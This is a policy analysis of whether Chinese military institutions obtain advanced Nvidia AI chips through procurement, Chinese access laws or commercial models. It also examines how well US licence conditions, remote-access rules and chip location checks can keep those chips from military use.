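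However, Article 14 covers intelligence work, which leaves out much of what the PLA does. A military intelligence bureau that wanted a model to sort intercepted messages could invoke the article fairly convincingly. An institute designing a missile's guidance system would have a much weaker claim. It would also have no obvious claim under the Cybersecurity Law, because that law's duty of technical support is owed to the police and state security organs.

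Compulsion also becomes less practical as the amount of computing grows. Adapting a model on eight chips would barely burden a large company, and a manager might agree to it just to avoid trouble. A frontier training run on 150,000 chips would need far more H200s than several large Chinese internet companies have obtained between them. The company would have to stop training its own models, and its customers, investors and employees would have reason to ask why. The military would find it easier to work with a willing contractor, which it could offer money, data or a share in the results.

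### Which routes would survive without the access laws

If China repealed the provisions that let its police and intelligence agencies demand data and support from companies, the state could still requisition chips in a mobilisation, because that power comes from separate defence laws. The PLA could still rent computing power, download open-weight models and pay companies to train systems for it. The state would most clearly lose the legal grounds to demand a model whose owner refuses to share it, and to make an unwilling company do military intelligence work in peacetime.

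The access laws would therefore matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Selling H200s to Alibaba could then improve a model that the PLA could not download, and a demand for data would be one way to get it. If Alibaba published the model's weights, the sale could help the PLA just as much without any demand. A company that promised to fight every government request would still help the military if it published a better model each year.

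## What Chinese military institutions have bought and used

Most public evidence about the PLA's American chips comes from procurement notices. Chinese state bodies, including many military units, publish these notices to announce planned purchases and invite bids, and may later name the winner and the price. Researchers search the notices for chip names or for specifications that match a particular Nvidia chip.

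A request is evidence that a unit wanted a chip, and an award is evidence that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves delivery. An award is still considerably better evidence of delivery than a request, because Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

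### Chips in the PLA's procurement records

The most detailed study of chip purchases comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), John Costello examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 540 that name a specific AI chip. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes these as requests from PLA units and military academies.

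The buyers include the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force, the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Another cyber unit ordered A100s, A800s and security equipment from four American companies in 2023. WireScreen thinks this unit was building a range for practising attacks. That is plausible, because a unit that only wanted to protect its own network would have little need for security equipment from four foreign companies.

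The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. One record may cover a single chip or hundreds. Some of the A100 orders may predate the US ban of 2022, and the A800 orders date from the year or so when Nvidia could still sell that chip in China. The H100 records are stronger evidence that the PLA got around the controls, because the United States restricted that chip before Nvidia had shipped many.

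The largest contract came from the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that has been on the Entity List since 2015. It paid Digital China, a publicly traded distributor, 396 million yuan (about US$55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the number or model of the GPUs, but the cluster would have about 3,800 if each server had eight.

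The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* points out that the records document suppliers' agreements but not final delivery. Costello's statement that his data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military is therefore too strong. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, so some requests went unfilled. Still, it is very unlikely that every supplier who won a contract failed to deliver. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, an earlier review of tenders, found that dozens of Chinese entities had bought and received Nvidia chips since the restrictions began. They included the Harbin Institute of Technology, a blacklisted university, which bought six A100s to train a model.

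In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found similar demand in a separate collection of documents. They counted hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most were requests to buy chips outright, but in July 2024 one unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Many of the PLA's documents require Chinese technology instead. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses.

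In January 2025 the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight restricted H100 chips, according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. The notice required "genuine licensed products". This presumably meant that the goods should not be counterfeit, since the US government is very unlikely to have licensed the sale of H100s to the Chinese military leadership.

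### Universities and a supercomputing centre

Universities do much of China's military research, and some of them have sought the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified at least seven in June 2026. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that specialise in defence research. Both are on the Entity List.

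Bloomberg's reporters searched procurement notices and the websites where laboratories and professors list their equipment. They counted universities that had, for example, done joint research with the PLA or transferred technology to it. They left out those that had only hosted military visits or recruiters. More than 25 universities and laboratories met this standard and were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Most of the requests were for small quantities, such as one eight-chip server. The reporters found no evidence that anyone had broken American export rules, and they could not tell whether the seven universities had obtained H200s.

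Five months later, Reuters answered that question for Northwestern Polytechnical, which works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that the university had bought two H200s in October and signed five contracts that year to rent computing on the H200 and older chips. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* then reported a September notice for two more H200s.

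The purposes were mixed. The October chips went to the university's management school, which has no obvious role in designing missiles. The cybersecurity school rented H200s to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Another institute rented A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Both civil engineers and designers of aircraft and missiles need such simulations.

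In August 2025, the Chinese military's medical university in Xi'an issued a tender for eight Nvidia H200 chips to support medical AI and research on detecting biological threats. Reuters' *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025) covers this tender in a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. The large orders in that review came from civilian data centres. One project in Xinjiang planned to use more than 8,000 H200s.

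Procurement notices may reveal little about a purchase. In June 2026 the Shandong Computing Center, also known as the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, awarded a smaller contract for Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and DGX Spark desktop AI computer. The notice gave the quantity only as "one batch", which at the contract price was probably a handful of machines. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) could not establish whether the cards were the restricted version or the one Nvidia makes for China. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China, but the centre is on the Entity List and cannot lawfully receive it without a licence.

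| Buyer | Date | Chips or computing | Price (yuan) | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | 2019–2025 | Cluster of 474 servers | 396 million | Award | WireScreen |
| PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | 2019–2025 | Rented GPU hours | 20 million | Award | WireScreen |
| Central Military Commission, logistics department | January 2025 | One server with eight H100s | – | Notice of intent | Exovera |
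| PLA research laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s | – | Request | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA Air Force Medical University | August 2025 | Eight H200s | – | Request | Reuters |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two seven-month rentals of eight-H200 servers | 882,700 | Award | Reuters |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | Rented computing on at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Purchase | Reuters |
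| Beihang University | April 2026 | Four A800s | 489,000 | Purchase | Reuters |
| Shandong Computing Center | June 2026 | "One batch" of RTX 5090 and DGX Spark | 148,500 | Award | Radio Free Asia |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | September 2026 | Two H200s | 796,000 | Purchase | AFP |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | Two H200s | 874,700 | Purchase | Reuters |

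### Who supplies the chips

Northwestern Polytechnical bought its October chips from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a company for which Reuters could not find contact details. Such obscure suppliers are typical. In 2024, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* traced purchases by 10 Chinese institutions to 11 little-known retailers, but Reuters could not determine whether the retailers were selling stock from before the ban.

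WireScreen mapped 374 suppliers. Some are large, publicly listed companies, while others have one employee and exist only to bid for contracts from a single blacklisted customer. One supplier switched from trading food to distributing GPUs on the day it changed its name. Military buyers also often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Inspur. These orders looked like purchases of domestic equipment, so anyone who searched only for American brands would miss them.

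Nvidia publicly lists some of the suppliers as partners. In July 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with WireScreen's procurement data. At least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 from blacklisted institutions, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, or buyers whose names the authorities had concealed. The customers included five of the Seven Sons and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan (US$250,000).

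The records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products, which weakens this finding. A partner might have sold a defence university ordinary storage equipment. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products from Nvidia. That reply also makes the partner label less meaningful, since a customer might reasonably assume that Nvidia had checked the company. Nvidia did not answer questions about how it vets its Chinese partners.

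Ownership is sometimes hard to trace even with good data. Changkuai, one of the partners, is a young server company whose website is registered to Hygon, a blacklisted chipmaker. The three inventors on its patents have the same names as inventors at Sugon, which the United States has accused of building supercomputers for the PLA. Changkuai itself is not on the Entity List, so an exporter that checked only its name would miss these connections.

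### Commercial AI models in military systems

The PLA also benefits from American chips indirectly, when it adopts models that Chinese companies trained on them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted help finding American ships and submarines, choosing targets and making deepfakes, among other things. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

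Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments. The researchers could not tell whether any had produced a working system that the PLA adopted. Their findings are hard for others to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them. The counts also depend on definitions. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found only 1,617 AI tenders among more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020, but Datenna searched for just two Chinese keywords, meaning "smart" and "intelligence".

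By 2025 PLA units were asking for commercial models by name. In March a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit requested DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda. In October Reuters reported that Norinco, the state arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

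None of this required DeepSeek's consent, because the company publishes its models' parameters. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 planned to use them with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version that DeepSeek built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Reuters reported in November 2024 that PLA researchers had already adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. A Chinese duty to share data doesn't explain that case, because the model came from an American company.

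McFaul and Bresnick argue that restricting chips would slow the PLA's adoption of AI, because commercial companies develop China's best models and the PLA then uses them. The size of the effect depends on how much the PLA needs the newest models. DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B were much smaller than the leading Chinese models of the time.

### Whether these quantities matter

Nvidia's main reply to these studies is that the number of chips involved is small. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was silly to imagine China's armed forces depending on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, responded to the WireScreen study by saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

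Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, agreed that most of the requests were on the scale of a research laboratory. But he said one eight-chip server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that the work would go significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. The calculations in the previous section support his claim about adaptation. Rizzo's figure matters only for a military that wants to train a leading model from scratch, and even then it is high for China, where DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

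The records also point to more than "a few dozen" chips. If suppliers had filled all 540 requests for named chips with one chip each, the PLA would have hundreds. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the other services, awarded its contract for GPU-hours to Paratera, a listed company that sells computing time. At 10 yuan per GPU-hour, the price one supplier quoted for the H800 in 2026, 20 million yuan would buy 2 million GPU-hours. That is about 230 chips running for a year, or over two-thirds of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. Paratera's actual price and chips could be quite different, and a framework contract may set a maximum that the buyer never reaches, but 230 chips is far more than a single laboratory server holds.

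The known military purchases are small compared with the civilian market. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters review found more than US$3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. The National University of Defense Technology's cluster would be less than 2% of that.

PLA units keep advertising for Nvidia's chips, which is hard to explain if the PLA has all the chips it needs, as Nvidia maintains. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that the units want Nvidia's chips because they are better and because Chinese factories make too few alternatives. In its annual report of 18 November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission similarly concluded that China was trying to evade the controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", and that Huawei's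 and Cambricon's chips still trailed Nvidia's and AMD's. It also cited Nvidia's CUDA software as a constraint that China had not overcome, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

The requests may have more to do with the software than with a shortage. If so, Nvidia would be right that the PLA could manage without its chips, but wrong that it makes no sense for the PLA to use them.

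### Whether the records show compulsion

None of these researchers has published a record of the state ordering a company to supply chips or computing. Each supplier they name won a contract, and the buyer agreed to pay. Two of them, Digital China and Paratera, are publicly listed companies, so the PLA does not depend only on tiny resellers.

The prices look commercial too. If each of Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200 rentals in January covered one server running around the clock, the university paid about 10.8 yuan per chip-hour. That is close to the 10 yuan a supplier quoted the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian institution, for the H800. A defence university that could use the state's power over companies would probably have paid less.

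But most of these buyers have no such power. The National Intelligence Law gives its powers to intelligence agencies, and a university or a logistics unit is neither the police nor a spy service. The Cyberspace Force unit that wanted to crack passwords might count as a military intelligence agency, but it still advertised for its servers. This is modest evidence that even units close to intelligence work usually buy what they need, perhaps because they can keep purchased machines in their own building.

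The failed tenders also suggest that not every PLA body can simply borrow Alibaba's servers. If every one could, a unit that received no acceptable bids would have an easy alternative, and fewer units would have used shell companies and disguised servers. Some units may still have turned to a large company after a tender failed, and no notice would record that.

Tenders are a poor place to look for compulsion, because an order under the National Intelligence Law would have no bidders or published price, and the company would have to keep it secret. The absence of such orders from 3,800 records is therefore almost no evidence of how often intelligence agencies make demands, though the records are good evidence of how military laboratories normally get computers.

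The public record is also shrinking. AFP found that both of Northwestern Polytechnical's H200 notices had disappeared by 12 November, the day after Reuters published its story. If Chinese institutions now hide more of their purchases, fewer public requests will not mean that demand has fallen.

These purchases are stronger evidence that the PLA wants American chips than that it gets them through Chinese law. The PLA requested H100s in 2025, when the United States was refusing nearly all sales of that chip to China, so denying Alibaba a licence would not by itself stop military units from seeking American chips. Larger legal sales could still help military buyers by giving resellers access to more chips. WireScreen found that several companies supplying Nvidia chips to Tsinghua University, a leading civilian institution, also had ties to military or blacklisted organisations.

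### The evidence that is missing

Delivery records would be the most useful additional evidence. Chinese institutions normally inspect and sign for equipment they receive, and those papers would list what arrived. Serial numbers would be even more useful, because Nvidia could match them to the original customer and find out where the chips left the legal supply chain. Without serial numbers, investigators cannot tell a chip smuggled last year from one Nvidia sold lawfully in 2021.

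Counting the PLA's orders for Chinese chips would directly test Nvidia's argument. If the same units ordered ten Huawei servers for every Nvidia server and reported no delays, the American chips would seem convenient rather than necessary. Fedasiuk's explanation would be much more convincing if those units' tenders for Huawei servers also failed for lack of supply. The count would still miss classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive systems.

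There is even less information about results. A request for a system that uses DeepSeek to help command drones does not show whether the system worked, or whether a better model or more chips would have improved it. Test reports or captured equipment might show this, but researchers who rely on open sources are unlikely to see either.

Rental contracts identify the company that sells the computing time but not the owner of the machines, which matters directly to American licensing. A company like Paratera may be reselling time on someone else's machines. Reuters found little information about where the servers Northwestern Polytechnical rented were operating. Military work could therefore be running on a large cloud company's chips without the company's knowledge, and without anyone having compelled it.

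## Whether licence conditions can keep chips from military use

The United States can take a middle position between refusing every sale and selling freely by selling chips to vetted civilian Chinese companies on the condition that they keep military users away from the chips. This has been official American policy on the H200 since January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said then that selling the chip "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026).

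Critics reply that a Chinese company cannot keep such a promise, because a state security officer could order the company to break it secretly. This objection is weaker for conditions that American officials can check without the company's help, but most of those have little to do with who uses the chips.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

Case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips must go from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites in third countries, such as a data centre that Alibaba might own in Malaysia. An exporter that does not supply the required certifications also faces a presumption of denial.

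| Condition | Who checks it | What a secret order in China could change |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than the application states | An independent American laboratory, by testing samples | Nothing |
| 25% payment to the US government | US customs | Nothing |
| No delay to American orders; computing power sold to China at most half of that sold in the United States for the same chip | BIS, from the exporter's figures | Nothing |
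| No military, intelligence or blacklisted users, on site or remotely | The exporter certifies it, largely on the buyer's word | The buyer could let such a user in and conceal it |
| Screening of cloud customers, and a list of remote users in China and seven other places | The buyer supplies the information and the exporter passes it to BIS | The buyer could leave a user off the list |
| Cloud companies do not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The exporter, through the buyer if necessary | The buyer could hand over a copy |
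| Physical security at the buyer's site | The exporter describes the buyer's measures | Officers with legal authority could enter anyway |

The testing laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. Its tests could detect whether an exporter shipped a faster chip than BIS approved, but not whether the buyer misused an approved chip.

The 25% payment comes from a proclamation separate from the BIS rule. President Trump issued it on 14 January, imposing a tariff on imports of certain chips that are not for American use, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff is due when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for the testing required before they go to China. It raises revenue and probably makes the chips more expensive,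 but it gives officials no information about the user.

The limit on volume is more useful for security. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. An order from Beijing cannot loosen the limit, because Nvidia and BIS count the chips before export. The limit also caps the number of American chips that the PLA could requisition in a war, which customer screening would not do.

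The conditions on users matter most to the argument about Chinese law. BIS defines a "military end user" to include national police and government intelligence organisations as well as armed forces, so a state security bureau that ran its own work on Alibaba's H200s would put Alibaba in breach. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not commit it to inspections in China.

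These checks could stop ordinary military customers. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which rented H200s in 2026, has been on the Entity List for years, and a cloud company that compared its customers with the list would find it. A reseller could hide the university's name unless the cloud company required resellers to screen their customers too. The list of remote users also covers only those "intended" at the time of the application, while a large cloud company's customers change every day. Throughout the first half of 2026, BIS had also suspended the rule that extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries, so a listed group's subsidiary could pass a name check.

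A secret order is harder to deal with. Suppose Alibaba signs the certification honestly, and a year later an intelligence officer demands a server. Alibaba's managers would risk detention if they told Nvidia. If they complied and kept quiet, the company could lose its American licences only if the US government found out. BIS could ask for usage records, but under Article 36 of the Data Security Law the company would probably need the Chinese government's approval to hand them over.

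But the critics overlook that an officer who demands computing power rarely needs it to come from American chips. Alibaba could give him a server that uses Huawei's chips or its own, and so obey the Chinese state without breaking its promise to Nvidia. The state would have some reason to accept, since China's best companies could lose their licences over a scandal. This would work less well for a job that depends on Nvidia's software or needs thousands of chips. It also would not reduce the total computing power available to the PLA, but the licence condition does not require that.

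The condition on trained models may be the most far-reaching. Read literally, it would stop a cloud company from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone who downloaded the model would be an undisclosed user. That would close the route by which PLA units have sought Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. But the rule does not mention open-weight models, and BIS may not have meant to ban them. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because there is no reliable way to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

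### Licences approved and chips shipped

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on licences for the H200 and MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The committee's chairman, the Republican Brian Mast, called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The committee singled out four buyers:

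| Buyer | Chips approved | Chips requested | Status on the Pentagon's 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Listed since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 950,000 | On the list withdrawn in February 2026; listed in June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | On the list withdrawn in February 2026; listed in June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | On the list withdrawn in February 2026; listed in June |

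Together these come to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies designated as Chinese military firms, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. His percentage is right for the Pentagon's list as it stood in November, but only Tencent, with 17% of the chips, was formally on the list when officials approved the licences. The Commerce Department almost certainly knew the Pentagon's view of the other three companies, though, because the Pentagon had posted their names for some minutes in February.

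The approvals did not break the January rule, which excludes military end users and companies on the Entity List but does not mention the 1260H list. It is debatable whether the rule should exclude companies on that list too. The Pentagon listed Tencent for "indirect affiliation with the PLA", and if that is accurate, Tencent is a questionable company to trust to keep the PLA off its servers. The data do not show what conditions Tencent accepted, or why BIS approved all of Tencent's request but only 8% of Alibaba's.

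Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", as Eastland and Ford reported. The Commerce Department pointed to the security requirements in its January rule. Neither addressed how anyone would discover a breach.

An approval permits a sale but does not mean that the chips have been shipped. Reuters reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that it was unclear how many of the approved chips had been shipped. No H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by May, when the data end, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. If each chip sold for $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

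That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. In any case, the licence conditions have barely been tested, because most of the approved chips have probably not reached the companies that promised to guard them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

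The January rule covers chips in China, while the rule that BIS released on 16 November covers chips elsewhere that Chinese companies use over a network. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or more than 20 other places under American arms embargoes. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

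An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the 12 million threshold. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also cross it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a single customer receive more than twice the threshold in a year without a licence.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that share work as a single system, even if only software connects them. A provider cannot avoid the rule by putting 700 chips in each of two connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000. These chips would be poorly suited to one large training run but adequate for running models or many smaller experiments. Participants in Tang and Tran's working group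 thought that if users could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it, which would bring many more harmless customers under scrutiny.

Exporters must now also obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them.

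Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS does not define "significant", though the 12-million threshold is a reasonable guess.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone. The computing power must serve only that purpose, the system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten noticed that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that data centres serving recommender systems also need a licence after 90 days. The exemption makes sense if the concern is Chinese companies training advanced models, but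 its conditions are weak protection against military use because BIS would depend on the operator's word that the chips are used for nothing else.

BIS may not have had the legal power to issue all of this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over cloud computing, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now bases its authority partly on treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips. It also says that its 2023 rule always required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's advice that companies in violation should report themselves. These may include companies that relied on the bureau's earlier guidance.

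The remote-access condition in the January rule has a firmer legal basis, because it is a term of a licence that the exporter asked for. Before the November rule, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) wrote in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS could restrict cloud access through licence conditions even though its regulations did not cover it directly. If a court struck down parts of the November rule, the promises that Tencent and Alibaba made to get H200s would probably survive. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to a separate National Law Review article (2026).

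### The headquarters test

Both rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS introduced this test in October 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The November rule goes further by requiring checks on who controls a customer as well as who owns it, so that a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

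The licence requirement depends on which government a company answers to, not on the company's conduct. Once it rents enough chips, a games studio in Chengdu that has never had a military customer triggers the same requirement for its data centre supplier as a contractor that works for the PLA every week. A Japanese company with a poor record on export controls does not trigger it. BIS can consider conduct only later, when it reviews an application. American companies benefit from the same logic. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with an American parent if the exporter files monthly reports.

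This test is close to the critics' view that being under Chinese jurisdiction is itself the risk. It is also practical, because an exporter can usually find out where a parent company is based but not whether the company has received a secret order. The test also accounts for the pressure that a parent company can put on a subsidiary abroad. But it applies equally to companies from Haiti and Zimbabwe, so BIS did not derive it from anything particular in China's National Intelligence Law.

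The two rules are hard to reconcile if Chinese law is the main concern. Under the January rule, Alibaba could get H200s for Hangzhou after case-by-case review, while the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial, even though Chinese police can enter only the Hangzhou building. Law firms disagree about whether this changed in November. A&O Shearman says case-by-case review is now open to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, while Katten says it applies only to chips destined for China or Macau. The rules may originally have favoured shipments to China because those chips pass through the United States for testing and tariffs, which lets Washington count them and take a share of the money. But that preference is hard to defend as a way of keeping chips from the Chinese state.

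### What location checks and inspections can detect

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server in a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies using a secret key built into its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from within 100 kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

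Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit. A smuggler can add delay to make the chip's position less certain, use unusually fast cables to make it seem closer than it is, or take over one of the trusted servers. Developers have tested a basic version on the H100, but Nvidia is introducing its own software on the newer Blackwell chips, so the H200s already sold to China may not have it.

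Location verification is a good way to find a chip that should be in Malaysia and has ended up in China, but it helps much less with a chip that BIS has licensed for China. Tang and Tran report that early versions locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. Nanjing is about 150 miles from Hangzhou, so a chip moved from Alibaba's data centre to a military laboratory in Nanjing could look as if it had never left. Better precision would require trusted servers inside China. Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in the H20, so it seems unlikely to welcome such servers.

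Inspectors can be more precise if they get into the building. They compare the machines' serial numbers with the exporter's records, but they also need to check that the machines work. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that had copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. American officials have arranged such visits in China with the Chinese commerce ministry, so a surprise inspection there is unlikely.

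Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and requiring the owner to send them to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A company that had resold its chips could not comply. The disruption to a large data centre would be minor, since staff routinely replace faulty chips.

None of these methods reveals whose work a chip is doing. If Alibaba lends a server to a military institute over a network, the server stays in its rack with the right serial number and passes every location check, and Alibaba can still bring it to the consulate on request. To detect the loan, someone would have to examine how Alibaba allocates its machines. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that multiply the number of chips each customer uses by their speed, the time used and the share of capacity in use, then compare the result with billing records. An audit could find a customer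 using far more computing power than its business explains. It would miss a customer using a single server or one renting through a front company.

A secret order would also undermine an audit of use more easily than a location check. The location check relies on a key inside the chip, which Alibaba cannot easily change even under state orders, while the audit relies on records that Alibaba keeps and could alter if ordered to hide a customer. Monitoring the computation itself is a more intrusive option, but Tang and Tran found experts wary of it, because it would expose a great deal about lawful users and might still misclassify a job split across several accounts. It would also give Chinese customers another reason to prefer Huawei.

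BIS has limited means to enforce licence conditions. Congress set aside at least $10 million in the 2026 budget for enforcing restrictions on the users and uses of advanced chips, and the administration asked for a 2027 budget of $450 million for the whole bureau. Avellar and Grunewald think private auditors would have to do much of the checking, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

### Bills in Congress

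Three bills would put parts of this system into law. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed advanced chips for China and some other countries. It would also write security requirements from the January rule into statute, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). A later administration could not then drop those requirements on its own. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026 over White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

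The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 26 March, and its chairman, Mast, said that exporters needed confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The bill would provide only part of that confidence for chips licensed to Chinese companies, because it covers where a chip is but not who logs in to it.

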